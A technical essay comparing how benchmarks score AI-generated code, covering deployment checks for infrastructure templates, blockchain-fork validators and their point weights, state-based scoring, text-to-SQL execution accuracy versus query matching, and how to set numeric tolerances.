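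Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, went further and created the resources. Their system, IaCGen, checks a template's format and schema and then deploys it in an Amazon account that contains nothing else. If a stage fails, the model gets the error and tries again. After each test IaCGen deletes everything, so the reset happens on the real service instead of a copy. The researchers chose CloudFormation, Amazon's own template language, partly because it groups a template's resources so that one command can delete them all, whereas a failed Terraform deployment can leave half-finished resources behind.

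Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed to deploy. On the first attempt, the six models produced a deployable template for only 21–30% of the 153 tasks. With up to 25 attempts and some hints from an engineer, every model exceeded 90%. (All six are from early 2025 or before, and current models would presumably need fewer attempts.)

Far fewer templates fulfilled the user's intent. For 51 sampled tasks, an engineer listed the resources and settings that the user needed. On average, only 25% of the models' final templates had all of them, and the best model reached 31%. The feedback probably explains part of this gap. A model can learn from Amazon's error messages why a template won't deploy, but a database with the wrong settings deploys without any message. Zhang and colleagues note that users often specify their requirements ambiguously, so some templates may also have lost marks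 for settings that the request left unclear. The check covered only the template, not the running resources, so it did not reach the last stage in the table.

The shallow stages can also produce false fails. IaCGen's format check rejected templates for extra spaces inside brackets, and its schema check rejected an unnecessary but harmless text-substitution function. Amazon would accept both. These two kinds of false fail made up 6% of all recorded errors.

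### What copies leave out

No one else trades on a fork while a script runs. On the live chain, other people's trades can move the price after a script looks it up but before its swap goes through, so a script that requires exactly the quoted amount of USDT will usually succeed on the fork but often revert on the live chain. Similarly, a deadline of a few seconds is long enough on a fork that processes each transaction immediately, but may be too short on the live chain when the network is busy.

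Prices from outside the chain also stay fixed at their values in the copied block. Lending contracts, for example, often rely on prices that other services post to the blockchain, but those services don't post to the fork. If a contract rejects old prices, a correct transaction may eventually fail.

Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications because the model can't see them and they don't affect the scoring. Notifications may still matter to the people who receive them. If a script creates a meeting, deletes it and creates it again, the calendar ends up correct, but the real service may have sent each guest three emails. The replicas imitate documented rate limits, which cap how many requests a program may send. In a real company, though, other programs may be using the same allowance.

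A test system can also lack resources that the real one has. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the most common error, at 15% of the total, was a template that left a value such as a login key or a network for the user to fill in. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models wrote templates as if these resources already existed. The test account was empty, but most companies that use Amazon's cloud have both a login key and a network, so some of the failed templates would have worked in their accounts once the user had filled in the values.

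## What a validator checks and how the checks become a score

After a script runs on the fork, the validator has the transaction, its receipt and two snapshots of the state. EVM-QuestBench's validators run a few yes-or-no checks on these and add up the points, to a maximum of 100.

### From parameters to checks

One task in Yang and colleagues' dataset is a token transfer. Its definition contains four phrasings, such as "Send {amount} {token_symbol} to address {to_address}", and rules for filling in the blanks. The runner draws an amount between 1 and 100 with two decimal places, say 42.5, and generates a random recipient. It gives these values to both the model and the validator, so the validator can check the result against the request even though nobody has written a solution. A model that reused a correct script memorised from an earlier run would send the wrong amount to the wrong address.

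The validator next converts the amount to the token's smallest units. With 18 decimals, 42.5 tokens is 42.5 × 10^18 units. The number of decimals is another parameter of the task, and a wrong value would make the validator reject every correct script.

A typical validator for a single transaction then makes four checks:

1. Did the transaction succeed? (30 points)
2. Did it go to the right contract, in this case the token's? (20 points)
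3. Did it call the right function, in this case `transfer`? (20 points)
4. Did the balances change by the right amount? (30 points)

Yang and colleagues write the score as a weighted sum over the set *C* of checks:

$$S_{\text{atomic}} = \sum_{c \in C} w_c \, [f_c(s, s')], \qquad \sum_{c \in C} w_c = 100.$$

Here *w*_c is the number of points for check *c*, and the bracket is 1 if the check succeeds on the states before and after and 0 otherwise. Checks 2 and 3 also need the transaction as an input, because balances don't show which function the script called.

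The checks give no partial credit. A script that sends 1% too much loses the same 30 points as one that is wrong by a factor of ten billion. The weights vary somewhat between tasks. A basic BNB transfer gives 25 points for the right recipient, and a call that increments a test contract's counter gives 40 for success.

### Fifteen percent of a balance

The instruction to transfer 15% of the user's BNB has slightly different checks: 30 points for success, 20 for the recipient, 20 for the amount and 30 for the balance change. If the account holds 80 BNB, the expected amount is 12 BNB, and a script that sends 12 BNB to the right address earns 100 points.

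Another model might read "15%" as 15 BNB. Its transaction succeeds and reaches the right person, so it earns 50 points if the balance check compares the change with the expected 12 BNB. The paper requires the sender's balance to fall by "amount + gas", but "amount" could mean the amount the user wanted or the amount the script sent. If it means the amount sent, the wrong transfer also passes the balance check and scores 80. The check would then be nearly useless, since a successful BNB transfer always moves the amount it specifies.

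Yang and colleagues report that weaker models made this mistake and that the validator caught it. However, the test account starts with 100 BNB. At exactly that balance, the two readings of the instruction give the same amount for every percentage (15% of 100 BNB is 15 BNB), so no validator could tell them apart. For the validator to catch the mistake with its 0.1% tolerance, the account must have held less than 99.9 BNB. Presumably the setup had spent some of the money before the runner took its snapshot. A starting balance of 80 BNB would avoid the problem.

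### What each signal proves

A receipt with status 1 proves that the transaction finished without reverting, but the transaction may still have had no effect. In the ERC-20 standard, `transfer` returns true or false, and Vogelsteller and Buterin warn callers not to assume that it never returns false. A token contract can therefore refuse a transfer by returning false instead of reverting. The receipt then has status 1 even though no tokens moved, and it has no field for the return value.

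A call to an address with no contract also succeeds, because the EVM treats the missing contract as an empty program, which finishes at once. If a script sends an `approve` call to a mistyped token address, the transaction gets status 1 but sets no allowance, and the user still pays the gas fee.

The receipt is still useful for other checks because it records the gas used. One task asks the model to transfer all of the user's BNB, which in practice means the balance minus the fee. The fee depends partly on the gas price in the model's own transaction, so the validator can't know the right amount in advance.

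The contract check establishes where the transaction went. The function check reads the first four bytes of the data field, which come from a hash of the function's name and parameter types. For `transfer` they are always `a9059cbb`, whatever the arguments, so a script that sends all the user's tokens to a stranger produces the same four bytes as a correct one.

Changes in balances and allowances are the most direct evidence that the task was done. On a fork, any change between the two recordings comes from the script, whereas on the live chain someone else's payment could arrive in between and hide a failure.

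Some tasks change no state. If the user asks for the current block number, the end state is the same whether or not the model answers correctly, so the validator has to check the returned value. This task gives 50 points for a successful query, 25 for including the required field, and the rest for a further check.

In 13 of these query tasks, none of the 1,300 attempts by 20 models reached 60 points. The fault is more likely in the benchmark than in all the models, because the 13 include the block-number task, which the dataset labels "easy". The cause may be the runner's rule that `executeSkill` must return a transaction, since the natural answer to a query is a number. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 38% of attempts at four other query tasks, all about tokens, reached 60 points.

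### Points for the expected route

Checks 2 and 3, together worth 40 points, compare the transaction with an expected call, so EVM-QuestBench still does some reference matching. The table shows the typical weights applied to the instruction "Swap 0.1 BNB to USDT", for which the validator expects a particular PancakeSwap function.

| Script | Success | Contract | Function | Balances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
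| Expected swap through PancakeSwap | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct swap through a rival with the same function | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Correct swap through a rival with a different function | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| PancakeSwap, but a stranger receives the USDT | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 70 |

The last script loses the user's money but scores higher than the correct swap above it. The weighted total in INTENT2TX produced the same kind of reversal, although Pan and colleagues calculate that total without running the code, whereas Yang and colleagues run it.

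Yang and colleagues count a score of at least 60 as a soft pass and require every check to succeed for a strict pass. All four scripts in the table get a soft pass, but only the first gets a strict one. No score threshold would separate the correct swaps from the wrong one, because the wrong one scores between them.

The method also matters in the task of burning (destroying) tokens. One phrasing of the task is just "Burn {amount} {token_symbol} tokens". The validator expects a `transfer` to the zero address, although the task's notes list `burn` among the functions the token must have. A model that called `burn` would destroy the right number of tokens but presumably lose the points for calling the expected function.

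The function check is easier to justify when the instruction names the function, as in "Call the increment() function", because the function is part of the request. It can also catch a risk that the end state on a fork doesn't reveal. Suppose an exchange already has an allowance of 50 tokens and the user wants to add 100. A script could call `increaseAllowance` with 100 or `approve` with 150, and on a fork both leave an allowance of 150. On the live chain, the exchange might spend the first 50 tokens just before the new transaction arrives. It could then spend another 100 if the script called `increaseAllowance`, but another 150 if it called `approve`. The dataset lists `approve` as a common mistake for this task, and on a fork only the function check can detect it.

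### Average scores and passes

Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 69.0 points on the 62 single-transaction tasks but strictly passed only 35 of them (56%). Those passes account for 3,500 of its 4,278 points, and the other 778 are partial credit. Across all 20 models, partial credit made up about a quarter of the points on these tasks. The published table covers models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, so the figures are useful here mainly for showing how the scoring works.

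The two measures can also rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 3,265 points and 22 strict passes, while MiMo-V2-Flash had 3,189 points and 25 strict passes. The pass count is more relevant to deciding whether to trust a model with an account, although it excludes correct swaps made through other exchanges. It is also too low if the 13 query tasks are faulty. Without those tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 35 of 49, or 71%.

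Partial credit is more useful to someone trying to improve a model. If only the balance check fails, for example, the model probably chose the right function but got an argument wrong. However, the separate check results show this more clearly than their sum.

### Workflows and the step penalty

Yang and colleagues score the 45 multi-step tasks, which they call composite tasks, by a different rule. The validator looks only at the final state, and the model loses points if it took too many rounds:

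$$\text{score} = b \cdot \min(1,\; m/n).$$

The base score *b* is 100 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. The model loses points if it uses more rounds, *n*, than the number of steps the task's author considers optimal, *m*. If the optimum is three, a model that reaches the right final state in three rounds gets 100 points, one that needs four gets 75, and one that needs six gets 50.

The base score gives no partial credit. In one task, the model must buy a token, add it and BNB to an exchange's reserves, and then stake the resulting shares by depositing them in another contract to earn rewards. If the model completes the first two steps but uses the wrong staking contract, it scores 0, but a single transaction with no correct effect can score 70. The leaderboard's total is the sum of the two kinds of score.

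The rule usually penalises a model for checking a balance first, because *n* includes queries as well as failed attempts. A model that looks up a balance and then completes a three-step task perfectly uses four rounds and scores 75, while a model that skips the lookup and happens to be right scores 100. This is an odd incentive for code that makes irreversible payments.

A model can look up values without incurring the penalty in two cases. Some tasks count lookups in the optimal number of steps. One has an optimum of six (a query, an approval, a swap, adding to the reserves, staking and a final verification), so a model loses nothing by including the lookups. A script can also read the balance inside `executeSkill` before it returns the transaction, as a script for the 15% transfer has to do. This uses no extra round, but the model must decide in advance what the code should do with the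 number. A separate query lets the model see an unexpected value and change its plan.

Retries cause a similar problem. Yang and colleagues conceded in an earlier version of the paper that the penalty can fail to distinguish poor planning from unstable execution. If a connection to the node fails and the model has to retry, it may lose as many points as it would for a bad plan. Counting only the transactions that reach the fork would remove both this problem and the penalty for looking things up.

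### A table that doesn't fit its definitions

Under these rules, a workflow scores at most 100 points, and scores zero if its final state is wrong. A model's composite score should therefore not exceed 100 times the number of workflows it passes. In the published table, 13 of the 20 models exceed this limit. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 13 passes, which allow at most 1,300 points, but its composite score is 2,367, and Devstral-2512 has 22 points even though it passed no workflows.

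The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 count against one possible explanation, which is that the base score is not always 0 or 100. Composite validators reuse the checks for single transactions, which give partial credit, so a workflow might get a base score of 70 without passing. But the table also reports each model's step efficiency, presumably the average of the factor min(1, *m*/*n*). If a model had a base score of 100 on every workflow, its average composite score would equal its step efficiency. Both are 88.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it must have had full base scores on practically all 45 workflows, yet the table lists 41 passes. The average composite score and step efficiency also match for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have about 38 and 39 passes.

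The composite column seems more likely to count soft passes, meaning workflows that still had at least 60 points after the step penalty, although the published paper states that it counts strict passes. An earlier version of the paper used 60 points as its only pass threshold, and the column may have kept that definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 5.9 rounds per workflow, compared with an average optimum of 3.3, so many of its completed workflows would have scored around 50 and not been counted.

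The totals also support this reading. The passes in the column add up to 49% of all composite attempts. Yang and colleagues separately report soft-pass rates for the ten most common kinds of workflow, and these average 48% when weighted by the number of attempts.

If this is right, the table understates how well Claude Haiku 4.5 did on workflows. A workflow earns at most 100 points, so a score of 2,367 requires at least 24 completed workflows, and the true number could be near 39 if the completed ones were about as slow as the rest. The model's main weakness would then be using too many rounds. Yang and colleagues instead take its 13 reported passes as confirmation that completing a workflow requires more than getting single actions right. They have released the validators but not the scores of individual attempts, so readers can't recount the passes from the published results.

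The full base scores suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed almost every workflow, but it strictly passed only 22 of 62 single-transaction tasks. The faulty query tasks explain part of the difference, as do the feedback and retries that models get in workflows. The final-state check may also be less strict than the checks on single transactions.

### Where the expected end state comes from

A validator needs an expected value to check a balance against. EVM-QuestBench's validators compute expected values from the task's parameters and the starting state, and only for the few quantities they check.

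The same approach can cover an entire system if the system is small. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with five databases, which hold a calendar, emails, website visits, customer records and project tasks. It has 69 task templates, each with a function that works out which changes a correct solution should make. One task asks the model to schedule a meeting with Sam at the earliest free time tomorrow if page views fell by more than 10% in the past week, and otherwise to send an email. The function determines which case applies and what the databases should contain afterwards. The scorer compares all five databases with the expected result and accepts only an exact match.

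This method ignores which calls the model made to reach the final state. In one of Styles and colleagues' examples, the model tries to add a task to a board called "Front End" and gets an error because the board's name is "Front end". It corrects the name and succeeds. The model passes because the final databases are correct, though a comparison of calls might fail it for the extra call. Requiring an exact match also imposes a strict frame condition, meaning that an unrequested change to any of the five databases fails the task.

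In return, every task must have exactly one correct outcome, so Styles and colleagues' instruction specifies the meeting's title and the email's wording. A request to "send Sam a friendly note" or a swap at a market price would have many acceptable results. The evaluator also trusts each function as a kind of solution, so an error in one would affect all ten tasks made from its template.

Another way to get the expected state is to run a reference solution. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, each task comes with a list of correct actions. The scorer runs these actions on a fresh copy of the database and requires the model's final database to be identical to the result. It also checks that the model told the customer certain facts. This method doesn't require a function for each kind of task, but someone has to supply the correct actions, and a mistake in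 them makes the expected state wrong.

A scorer can also compare changes instead of end states. *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to build practice environments with databases and tools. The system first finds a sequence of tool calls, runs it to check that it works, and then writes a user request to fit it. The reward depends partly on how well the change in the environment's state fulfils the user's intent. Because the request was written to fit known calls, the changes those calls make are an obvious standard of comparison. INTENT2TX, by Pan and colleagues, similarly compares the token movements caused by the reference transaction with those caused by the model's.

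Both replay and comparison of changes still use reference code in the validator. The model's code can take different steps from the reference, but it must produce the same result. This is a problem if the instruction allows several results and the reference shows only one.

Comparing changes can work better than comparing end states when the two runs start from different states. Suppose the reference sent 12 BNB from an account with 80, and the model's script sends 12 BNB from an account with 95. Ignoring gas, the final balances are 68 and 83, so comparing end states would reject the script, while comparing changes would accept it because both accounts fell by 12 BNB. But if the instruction was to send 15% of the balance, the correct amount from the second account is 14.25 BNB, and comparing changes would reject a correct script. A validator that computes the expected amount from the instruction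 and the starting balance gets both cases right.

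## Where the two methods disagree on the same outputs

Pan and colleagues scored 16 models on INTENT2TX by both methods and got very different results. They compared fields, and for the single-step tasks they also ran the reference and each model's answer on a fork, calling the two state-equivalent if the resulting changes agreed to within 1%.

| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Hard match | Ran successfully | State-equivalent |
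|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1% | 51.3% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 41% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | No | 6% | 61.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | Yes | 39% | 74.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0% | 22.1% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 19% | 50.5% | 49.2% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that exact matching substantially underestimates what models can do. This is plausible, since exact matching rejects harmless differences such as a different parameter name or a later deadline. But the table doesn't quite prove it, for two reasons.

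### Two problems with the comparison

The hard-match rate covers all the sampled tasks, while the last two columns cover only tasks whose reference transaction ran successfully on the fork. Every reference transaction had succeeded on the real chain, but some may have failed on the fork because they depended on an earlier transaction in the same block, such as an approval. The fork copies the chain as it stood one block earlier, so it lacks that transaction.

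The paper doesn't say how many tasks dropped out. Let *f* be the share that remained. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.5 gave state-equivalent answers on at least 0.472*f* of all tasks. This exceeds its hard-match rate of 1% unless *f* is below about 2%, so the missing tasks can't explain that gap. With examples, the lower bound is 0.706*f*, which exceeds the hard-match rate of 41% only if *f* is above 58%. It seems likely that *f* is that high, but the published figures don't establish it.

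The more serious problem is that the comparison may cover only token balances. The paper defines state consistency by "account-level state changes (e.g., token balance deltas)" and names no other field. Approvals and votes don't move tokens, so if the scorer compares only balances, a model could approve the wrong exchange, or vote against a proposal instead of for it, and still match the reference.

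The code could even do nothing and still match the reference's balance changes. In one of the paper's multi-step examples, Ministral 14B sent its calls to the null address, which has no contract, so they would succeed without any effect. If a model made this mistake on a task that asked for an approval, neither its code nor the reference would change any balances, so the two would match exactly.

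Llama 3.1 8B's results are consistent with some false passes of this kind. Without examples, its average logic score was 0.33, so it often chose the wrong contract or function. Yet 94% of its transactions that ran were state-equivalent. Perhaps nearly all the wrong transactions reverted or could not be encoded, but some may have passed because neither they nor the reference moved any tokens. Comparing balances does test transfers and swaps, which are among the most common tasks in the dataset. State-equivalence rates for each task category would show how much the problem matters, but the paper gives only overall rates.

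The inference that matching underestimates ability is therefore probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The two measures also rank the models differently. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a hard-match rate of 1%, but their state-equivalence rates were 47% and 62%. Calculated from the published tables, the rank correlation between the two measures across all 16 models is 0.60 without examples and 0.89 with them. It rises partly because the hard-match rates are no longer all close to zero.

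### Database queries

Researchers in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query, have compared the two methods for longer. Most benchmark queries only read the database, so they leave no changed state to check. Instead, the scorer runs the model's query and a reference query and compares the rows they return, a measure called execution accuracy. Like the state comparison in INTENT2TX, it requires running the code but still depends on a reference.

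The alternative is to compare the queries themselves. A survey, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), gives the example of two queries for active employees in the sales department. They differ only in whether they check the department or the employee's status first, so they return the same rows but fail an exact match. Spider, a widely used benchmark from 2018, adopted a looser version called exact set match, which splits each query into clauses and ignores their order. This still fails some correct queries. For example, it treats finding the latest date with `MAX` as different from sorting the dates in descending order and taking the first.

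Execution accuracy accepts both, but it has false passes instead. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, give this pair of queries:

```sql
SELECT name FROM dogs;
SELECT name FROM dogs WHERE age < 10;
```

If the test database has no dogs aged ten or over, a query limited to dogs under ten returns the same names as one without that limit. A model that adds the limit for no reason will then pass a check of the returned names.

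Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, addressed this by running each query on many databases, chosen to expose likely mistakes. For each of Spider's 1,034 development questions, they did the following:

1. They made slightly altered copies of the reference query, 94 on average, with one change each. One copy might have `age > 34` where the reference has `age >= 34`.
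2. They generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout, and included values from the reference and close variants, such as 34 and 35.
3. They kept a database only if it gave different results for the reference and some altered copy that no database kept so far had caught.

This left an average of 42 databases per question. A model's query passes only if it returns the same rows as the reference on all of them. Spider's original databases missed 5% of the altered copies, while the random databases missed less than 1%. However, running all the reference queries takes 75 minutes on one processor instead of 1.2.

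Zhong and colleagues then rescored 21 systems that researchers had submitted to Spider, and treated the test suite's verdict as the truth. Running queries on the single original database gave false passes on 6.5% of questions on average, and on 11% of the hardest group. Exact set match gave false passes on 0.5% and false fails on 2.6%, though one system had false fails on 8.1%. (These figures are for a corrected version of exact set match. The official script had a bug that made it ignore join conditions, which state how rows from two tables fit together.)

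The single database produced more errors than exact set match but ranked the systems more accurately. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Measured against the test suite's ranking, it was 0.98 for the single database and 0.91 for exact set match. The single database's false passes raised every system's score by a similar amount, while exact set match penalised some systems much more than others. With the bug in the official script, τ for exact set match was 0.40.

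The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen queries that exact set match had rejected and the test suite had accepted. All 100 were equivalent to the reference. This is good evidence that the test suite was right in those disagreements, but the researchers didn't check queries that the suite rejected and exact set match accepted. They also didn't check whether the reference queries answered the questions.

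### When the reference is the weaker answer

In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) took 102 Spider questions on which two systems had both failed the test suite, and had two annotators judge each query without knowing its source. The annotators accepted 82% of the queries from DIN-SQL, a system built on GPT-4, but only 67% of the reference queries. For a question about the names of car makers, DIN-SQL returned "Ford Motor Company" and the reference returned "Ford", so both scoring methods rejected a reasonable answer.

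The two authors, who had also built DIN-SQL, did the annotation themselves, and the sample contained only questions that both systems had failed. The 82% therefore doesn't estimate DIN-SQL's general accuracy, but it does show a limit of the test-suite remedy. Testing on more databases reduces false passes, but it can't correct a wrong reference that causes a correct answer to fail. It also gives a query based on another reasonable reading of the question more chances to fail.

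More recent work suggests this problem is larger. In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) replaced random databases with a targeted search. Their program translates both queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to find a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the results differ. They tested ten systems on the 1,533 development questions of BIRD, a harder benchmark than Spider. Accuracy was 10 to 14 percentage points lower than on BIRD's usual test, which uses one database. The top system, CSC-32B, fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth.

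Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences for CSC-32B and found the reference at fault in more than half. They attributed only 26% mainly to the model's query and 10% to an ambiguous question. If the sample is typical, CSC-32B's own errors explain about 3.5 of the 13.5 points it lost, so the lower scores mostly don't mean that the models were worse than they had seemed.

One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where the codes "-" and "+-" mean normal. The reference contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. Its author presumably wanted to exclude both codes, but SQL treats the second half as false, so the condition excludes only "-". The reference and the model's query return the same birthday on BIRD's database, so comparing their results there did not reveal the mistake. None of the ten systems wrote a query equivalent to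 this reference.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited part of BIRD and a newer version of Spider, and likewise found errors throughout both.

### What experts accept

*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared several scorers with human judgement on 585 queries from text-to-SQL systems, each judged by two experts who agreed on the verdict. The ROSE scorer is based on a language model. When a query's results differ from the reference's, it first judges the query without the reference, then uses the reference to look for objections.

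The paper reports accuracy and other agreement statistics, from which one can work out the counts:

| Scorer | Correct queries accepted (of 426) | Wrong queries accepted (of 159) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4 | 0 |
| Enhanced tree match | 49 | 0 |
| Execution accuracy | 171 | 3 |
| ROSE, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge | 387 | 9 |

Running the queries was far better than matching them, but it still rejected 60% of the correct ones. These rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary output. Execution accuracy accepted only 30% of the sample, while most of the systems that produced the sample score between 50% and 72% on BIRD, so the sample seems to contain unusually many failures. Pei and colleagues also kept only queries on which the experts agreed, which leaves out the most ambiguous cases.

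The second row contradicts an earlier result. Ascoli and colleagues proposed enhanced tree match, which compares queries by their syntax trees after applying a list of rules, for instance that `MAX` and sorting can be equivalent. Across nine models, they found that its false-pass rate was at most 0.3% and its false-fail rate at most 2.7%, compared with up to 23.0% and 28.9% for the standard measures. In Pei and colleagues' sample, however, enhanced tree match rejected 377 of 426 correct queries.

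The unusual sample can explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the studies' different definitions of "correct". Ascoli and colleagues ask whether a query is equivalent to the reference, while Pei and colleagues ask whether it answers the user's question. A better matching rule can avoid wrongly failing queries that are equivalent to the reference, but it will still fail queries that answer the question without being equivalent to the reference.

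The choice of measure can also change how systems rank. When Pei and colleagues rescored 19 systems on 500 BIRD questions, GPT-5 had lower execution accuracy than CSC-SQL, a smaller model trained for text-to-SQL (55.7% to 71.5%), but a higher ROSE score (88.9% to 78.3%). Pei and colleagues think that training on BIRD teaches a model the style of BIRD's references, which helps with execution accuracy even when that style has nothing to do with the question.

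I would not take the 88.9% literally, if only because o3 made some mistakes in the expert sample.

ROSE's judge and GPT-5 also come from the same company and may interpret ambiguous questions the same way. But the direction of the gap is consistent with the other studies. By ROSE's own labels, wrong references account for about 45% of its disagreements with execution accuracy, and ambiguous questions for another 10%.

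Execution accuracy works even less well when the same query can return different results. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) studies queries that call a language model while they run, for example to decide whether a review is positive. On two database systems, execution accuracy accepted only 36% and 25% of the queries that people had judged correct. It also wrongly passed a query that left out a required `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicate rows, because the test database had no duplicates.

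### Infrastructure code

In *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025) report both text similarity and how often the scripts pass checks for Terraform. They ran GPT-5 on IaC-Eval with five prompting methods. The fifth, MACOG, is their own system, in which several agents write a script and repair it using validators. CodeBERTScore resembles BLEU but compares a language model's numerical representations of the symbols, so different words with similar meanings can match.

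| Method, with GPT-5 | BLEU | CodeBERTScore | IaC-Eval success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples | 5.7 | 72.4 | 12.5% |
| Examples and written reasoning | 3.4 | 70.9 | 10.2% |
| Several attempts with error messages | 5.5 | 71.1 | 35.8% |
| Similar solved tasks | 10.7 | 76.4 | 54.9% |
| MACOG | 11.9 | 80.5 | 74.0% |

Both text measures put nine of the ten possible pairs of methods in the same order as IaC-Eval, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro they agree on all ten. But the text measures poorly reflect the size of an improvement. Giving GPT-5 error messages nearly tripled its success rate compared with giving it a few examples, while both text scores fell slightly. An error message may lead the model to correct one invalid field, which makes the script work but hardly changes its resemblance to the reference.

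The researchers also removed MACOG's components one at a time. Although a missing security setting is a small change to the text, removing the agent that checks security rules lowered success from 74.0% to 61.5%, the second-largest of the seven drops. BLEU fell only from 11.9 to 10.8, the fourth-largest drop.

These results need some caution because MACOG repairs its scripts with the same kinds of checks that IaC-Eval uses for scoring, which may favour it on that measure. Also, the caption of another table that includes the 74.0% describes MACOG's scores as "placeholder values". The contrast between examples and error messages doesn't depend on MACOG's figures, but the results for its components do.

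### The four combinations of verdicts

The table below gives an example of each combination. Three are model answers printed by Pan and colleagues, with their scoring rules applied to each transaction. The fourth, from Ascoli and colleagues, is an output that passes when compared with the reference but fails when scored by running it. This combination is very unlikely with INTENT2TX's hard match, because a transaction passes only if it is the same as the reference, and so it has the same effects on the same fork.

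| | Running the code: accept | Running the code: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching: accept** | Claude Opus 4.5 transfers Bounce tokens with the same contract, recipient and amount as the reference. | A query joins dogs to breeds by the breed's name instead of its code. Exact set match ignores the join condition, but the rows differ. |
| **Matching: reject** | Claude Opus 4.5 sends 15,107,747 SPELL and the reference sends 15,107,747.49. The amounts don't match, but they differ by far less than 1%. | Claude Haiku 4.5 swaps 0.0534 ETH with a deadline in March 2025, eight months before the original transaction. The deadline doesn't match, and the swap reverts. |

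## Setting tolerances

Claude Opus 4.5's SPELL transfer, in the table above, passed the state comparison because Pan and colleagues accept balance changes within 1% of the reference's. Validators need some tolerance because correct scripts often miss the expected number slightly. But a looser tolerance lets through more scripts that are slightly wrong, and a small percentage of a large payment can be a lot of money.

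### Why correct scripts miss the expected number

The right tolerance depends on where the deviation comes from. A validator can calculate and subtract some deviations, so the tolerance doesn't have to cover them.

| Source of deviation | Example | What the validator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gas fee | A transfer of 1 ETH lowers the sender's balance by 1.0042 ETH | Read the fee from the receipt and subtract it |
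| Price impact | A large order gets a worse price than a small one | Compute the output from the exchange's reserves |
| Accrued interest | A debt grows between two blocks | Compute it from the rate and the time elapsed |
| Integer rounding | 15% of a balance isn't a whole number of units | Allow a few of the smallest units |
| Choice of exchange | A rival exchange pays slightly more or less | Allow a percentage |
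| Timestamps and generated identifiers | Two correct runs create the same event with different IDs | Ignore the field or control its value |

A validator that leaves out the gas fee would fail correct code only on small transfers. The 0.0042 ETH fee is 0.42% of a 1 ETH transfer, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.1%, but only 0.0042% of a 100 ETH transfer. Someone who tested the validator only on large transfers would not notice the mistake.

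A validator on a fork can also compute the price impact. PancakeSwap sets its price by the ratio of the two currencies in a shared reserve, and every trade shifts that ratio. If the reserve holds *X* BNB and *Y* USDT, the usual formula for the USDT that a seller of *d* BNB receives, before the exchange's fee, is

$$\text{output} = \frac{Y d}{X + d}.$$

Suppose the reserve holds 1,000 BNB and 600,000 USDT, so the quoted price is 600 USDT. Someone who sells 0.1 BNB gets 59.99 USDT instead of 60, which is almost no difference. Someone who sells 60 BNB gets 33,962 USDT instead of 36,000, or 5.7% less. If the validator multiplied the amount by the quoted price and allowed a 5% deviation, it would reject this correct swap.

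With the formula, the validator needs almost no margin for a script that uses this reserve. Nobody else trades on the fork, so the same swap from the same snapshot should return the same amount, although Yang and colleagues justify their swap tolerance by the "non-determinism" of such exchanges. A percentage tolerance is still useful if the validator accepts swaps through other exchanges, whose prices differ.

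Timestamps and identifiers need different treatment because a percentage of an ID is meaningless. Agent-Diff (Pysklo et al.) uses no numeric margin. Its validators check whether a field equals a given value or contains a given text. As part of a wider rule on side effects, each task also lists fields to ignore, such as `updated_at` and automatically generated IDs. These lists should be short, because ignoring a field means accepting any value in it. A task can ignore the time a calendar event was last updated, which is a by-product, but it should check the start time if the user asked for a particular one, as is usually the case.

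Evaluators can also fix values that change between runs, or leave them out of the comparison. For tasks that span several services, Sun and colleagues set "now" to one timestamp so that dates don't drift between runs. They also compare database records by their content instead of their generated IDs.

### The relative rule

For amounts, the usual rule is relative. If Δ\* is the expected change, Δ the measured change and ε the tolerance, the validator accepts the result when

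$$|\Delta - \Delta^*| \le \varepsilon \, |\Delta^*|.$$

Yang and colleagues choose ε separately for each kind of task:

| Task | ε | Accepted results |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 100 tokens | 0 | Exactly 100 |
| Transfer 100 tokens | 0.1% | 99.9 to 100.1 |
| Swap BNB for an expected 60 USDT | 5% | 57 to 63, if the rule applies in both directions |

The tolerance for adding currencies to an exchange's reserves is also 5%. For staking, the paper mentions only a "small relative tolerance", without a figure.

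Pan and colleagues instead use a 1% tolerance for every kind of transaction. This may suit swaps but is very loose for transfers. In the SPELL example, 1% of the amount is about 151,000 tokens, so a script could send 150,000 too few and still pass. The instruction gives the amount to two decimal places, so a tolerance of 0.005 tokens would have covered the rounding.

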